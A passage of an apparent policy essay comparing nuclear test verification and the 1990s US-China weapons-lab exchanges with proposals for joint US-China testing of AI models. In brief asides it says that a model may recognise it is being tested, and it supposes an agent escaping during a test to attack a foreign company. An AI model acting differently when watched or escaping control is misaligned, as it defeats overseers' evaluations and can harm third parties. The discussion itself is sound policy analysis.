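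Combining several methods reduced only random errors. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor *K*, their combined estimate is accurate to within *K* to the power 1/√*Z*. Two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Adding methods doesn't correct an error they all share, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about the rock or about how to prompt a model.

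The comparison between nuclear test monitoring and AI evaluation is weakest in what each measures. An explosion has one yield, which people can estimate from another country. Estimates from a seismic array in Norway for four explosions in Kazakhstan were within 30 percent of the yields a Soviet journal later published. A model has no single ability score that a better test could reveal. DeepSeek's R1-0528 got different Cybench scores in Shanghai and at CAISI, and it might score higher than either with better tools. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a bomb cannot do.

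Nuclear explosions are easy to count. Between 1976 and 1990, observers counted about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions. Nobody outside an AI company can similarly count the models it has trained but kept private. However, testers can rerun an open-weight model, which they cannot do with an exploded bomb.

Better measurement didn't quickly settle the political argument either. Several reviews found no technical basis for the charge that the Soviets had broken the limit. Yet in June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States considered violations likely because it couldn't verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The House Homeland Security Committee's warning about Chinese models could lead to the same reasoning, with uncertainty about a rival treated as evidence against it.

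### Weapons scientists in Beijing and Los Alamos

The United States and China have their own history of technical cooperation, which began with personal contacts. Hecker (2026), who directed the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives a participant's account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s with an American who later joined Los Alamos. From the late 1970s, Yang arranged visits between the laboratory and China's weapons scientists. He also got a retired Los Alamos director access to the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur.

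When Hecker planned his own visit in 1994, Yang advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". As a scientist he could deal directly with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, while as an official he would have to go through the defence authorities in Beijing.

That July a State Department official wrote to the Energy Department asking it to set up exchanges between the weapons laboratories. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, treats this letter as the start of the programme, which she helped to run at Sandia National Laboratories. Hecker replies that the letter followed more than a decade of contacts and a proposal he had taken to Washington in June. He has an interest in stressing his own part, but the visits plainly came first, and the letter authorised work with institutions that American scientists already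 knew. The exchanges are therefore stronger evidence than the 1988 experiment that unofficial contact can prepare the way for an official programme.

Government approval brought oversight by officials from six American agencies, who limited the exchanges mainly to arms control and the protection of nuclear material. Hecker had also wanted to include basic science, to build trust before taking up harder subjects. He says the two sides' weapons researchers lost the close ties they had formed.

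The main project demonstrated how to guard nuclear material and detect when any goes missing. It took place at the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing, over a week in June 1998 by Hecker's account. In the plan Prindle describes, the Chinese side supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material, and instruments that measure it without damaging it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. The audience was Chinese officials and managers from the nuclear industry. Neither side had to reveal anything about its warheads, and both countries would be safer if the material were protected from theft.

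In 1996 the Americans proposed that both sides analyse seismic waves from mining explosions to help monitor a ban on nuclear tests. A Chinese institute that had run nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the yields of past tests. A Chinese AI laboratory could have a similar reason to withhold test transcripts that seem harmless to Americans.

Prindle's evidence that the exchanges influenced Chinese policy is thin. In August 1997 the Americans held a workshop in Beijing on controlling nuclear exports, and China issued new rules on the subject the same week, though officials must have drafted them earlier. But a representative of the Chinese weapons academy left the workshop wanting his scientists to have a similar role, and said "the government has to listen to us". The workshop may have helped Chinese specialists make their case at home.

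### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended because of separate accusations about satellite companies and nuclear espionage. In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it widened the inquiry to include espionage at the nuclear laboratories. Its classified report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

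A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence, confirmed that China had obtained secrets by spying but thought it had more likely used them to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker says that the panel also saw possible value in the laboratories' contacts and wanted a separate assessment of them, but that Washington ignored this advice.

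All contact under the programme stopped, even though it was cleared of any involvement in the scandal, as Busch (2002) points out in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*. Lawrence Livermore, the third weapons laboratory, insisted in its reply, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), that "elaborate controls" had governed the exchanges from the beginning. Those controls may have helped to clear the programme.

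The damage lasted because both sides felt wronged. When the Bush administration tried to resume the exchanges, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter saying the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would write "legal" but not "beneficial". A former head of the Chinese weapons academy told Hecker that the report had humiliated his colleagues by making the Chinese public believe their achievements were stolen.

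Civilian institutes resumed working together and held another demonstration in 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. Academics also kept up unofficial contact with the weapons scientists. John Lewis, a political scientist at Stanford, kept his connections throughout, and Hecker later joined him there and held workshops with Chinese weapons specialists for years. However, Hecker cites a review by Brad Roberts, who found that several semi-official nuclear dialogues had improved each side's understanding of the other but produced no sustained change in policy.

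A dispute over distillation could end a joint AI test in the same way. Careful records would help the testers clear their names, but perhaps only after the work had ended. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. Hecker thinks it sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

AI evaluation differs from nuclear security in that better elicitation can make a model more useful, whereas better locks and accounting software don't make a bomb more powerful. Sceptics of cooperation could also cite Hecker's own history. He believes that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, and that China's weapons academy later followed the American approach to maintaining weapons without testing them. The academy is now competitive in most of that work. Hecker mainly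 credits China's own investment, and the weapons laboratories had stopped cooperating long before most of the progress. But his account suggests that methods can be worth more to a rival than facts, which is a reason to choose carefully which AI testing methods to share.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and give companies a competitive advantage. The promise doesn't cover spying for other purposes. Stealing a jet engine design for an aircraft manufacturer's profit would break it, but stealing the design only for the air force might not. The intrusion would look the same to the company that lost the design. The word "knowingly" also lets a government claim that it didn't know what its hackers were doing.

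Kimmel, a former diplomat, judges the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, but he gives no figures for hacking before and after it. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because a fall in detected attacks could mean that the hackers had stopped, switched to military targets, or become better at hiding. To prove a breach, investigators would have to show who the hackers worked for and why they wanted the data.

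In the argument over distillation, outsiders can't easily check the American claim that Beijing probably knew about it. A pledge that neither government would knowingly permit the release of dangerous models would be similarly hard to check, and would add a dispute about which models are dangerous.

An agreement to test avoids much of this if it specifies actions, such as each government running the same 200 tasks on GLM-5.2 by a certain date and handing over the transcripts. Intent would still matter if an agent escaped during the test and attacked a company in the other country. The testers' instructions to the agent would be useful evidence if the other government believed the logs were complete.

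### Private owners and short deadlines

In the nuclear cases, governments controlled the bombs and owned or oversaw the weapons laboratories, so the US government could invite Soviet scientists to Nevada without a company's consent. It can't offer Chinese testers a closed model as easily, because the developer may refuse. Private researchers can download open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 without the Chinese government's permission, which gives them more freedom than NRDC had when its scientists needed Soviet permission to put a seismometer in Kazakhstan.

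The nuclear work was also slow. The Senate approved the 150-kiloton treaty sixteen years after it was signed, and the American and Chinese laboratories held their demonstration about four years after the State Department's letter. The definition of a kiloton did not change while the governments argued, but the limit lost some of its importance because more accurate missiles reduced the need for large warheads.

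AI leaves much less time, because new models replace old ones within months. A test that takes four years to arrange would begin with models that few people still use. Negotiators would do better to agree on how to choose and test current models than to write a particular model or score into the agreement. The test tasks would also need regular replacement, since a hacking puzzle that today's models can't solve may be too easy for next year's.
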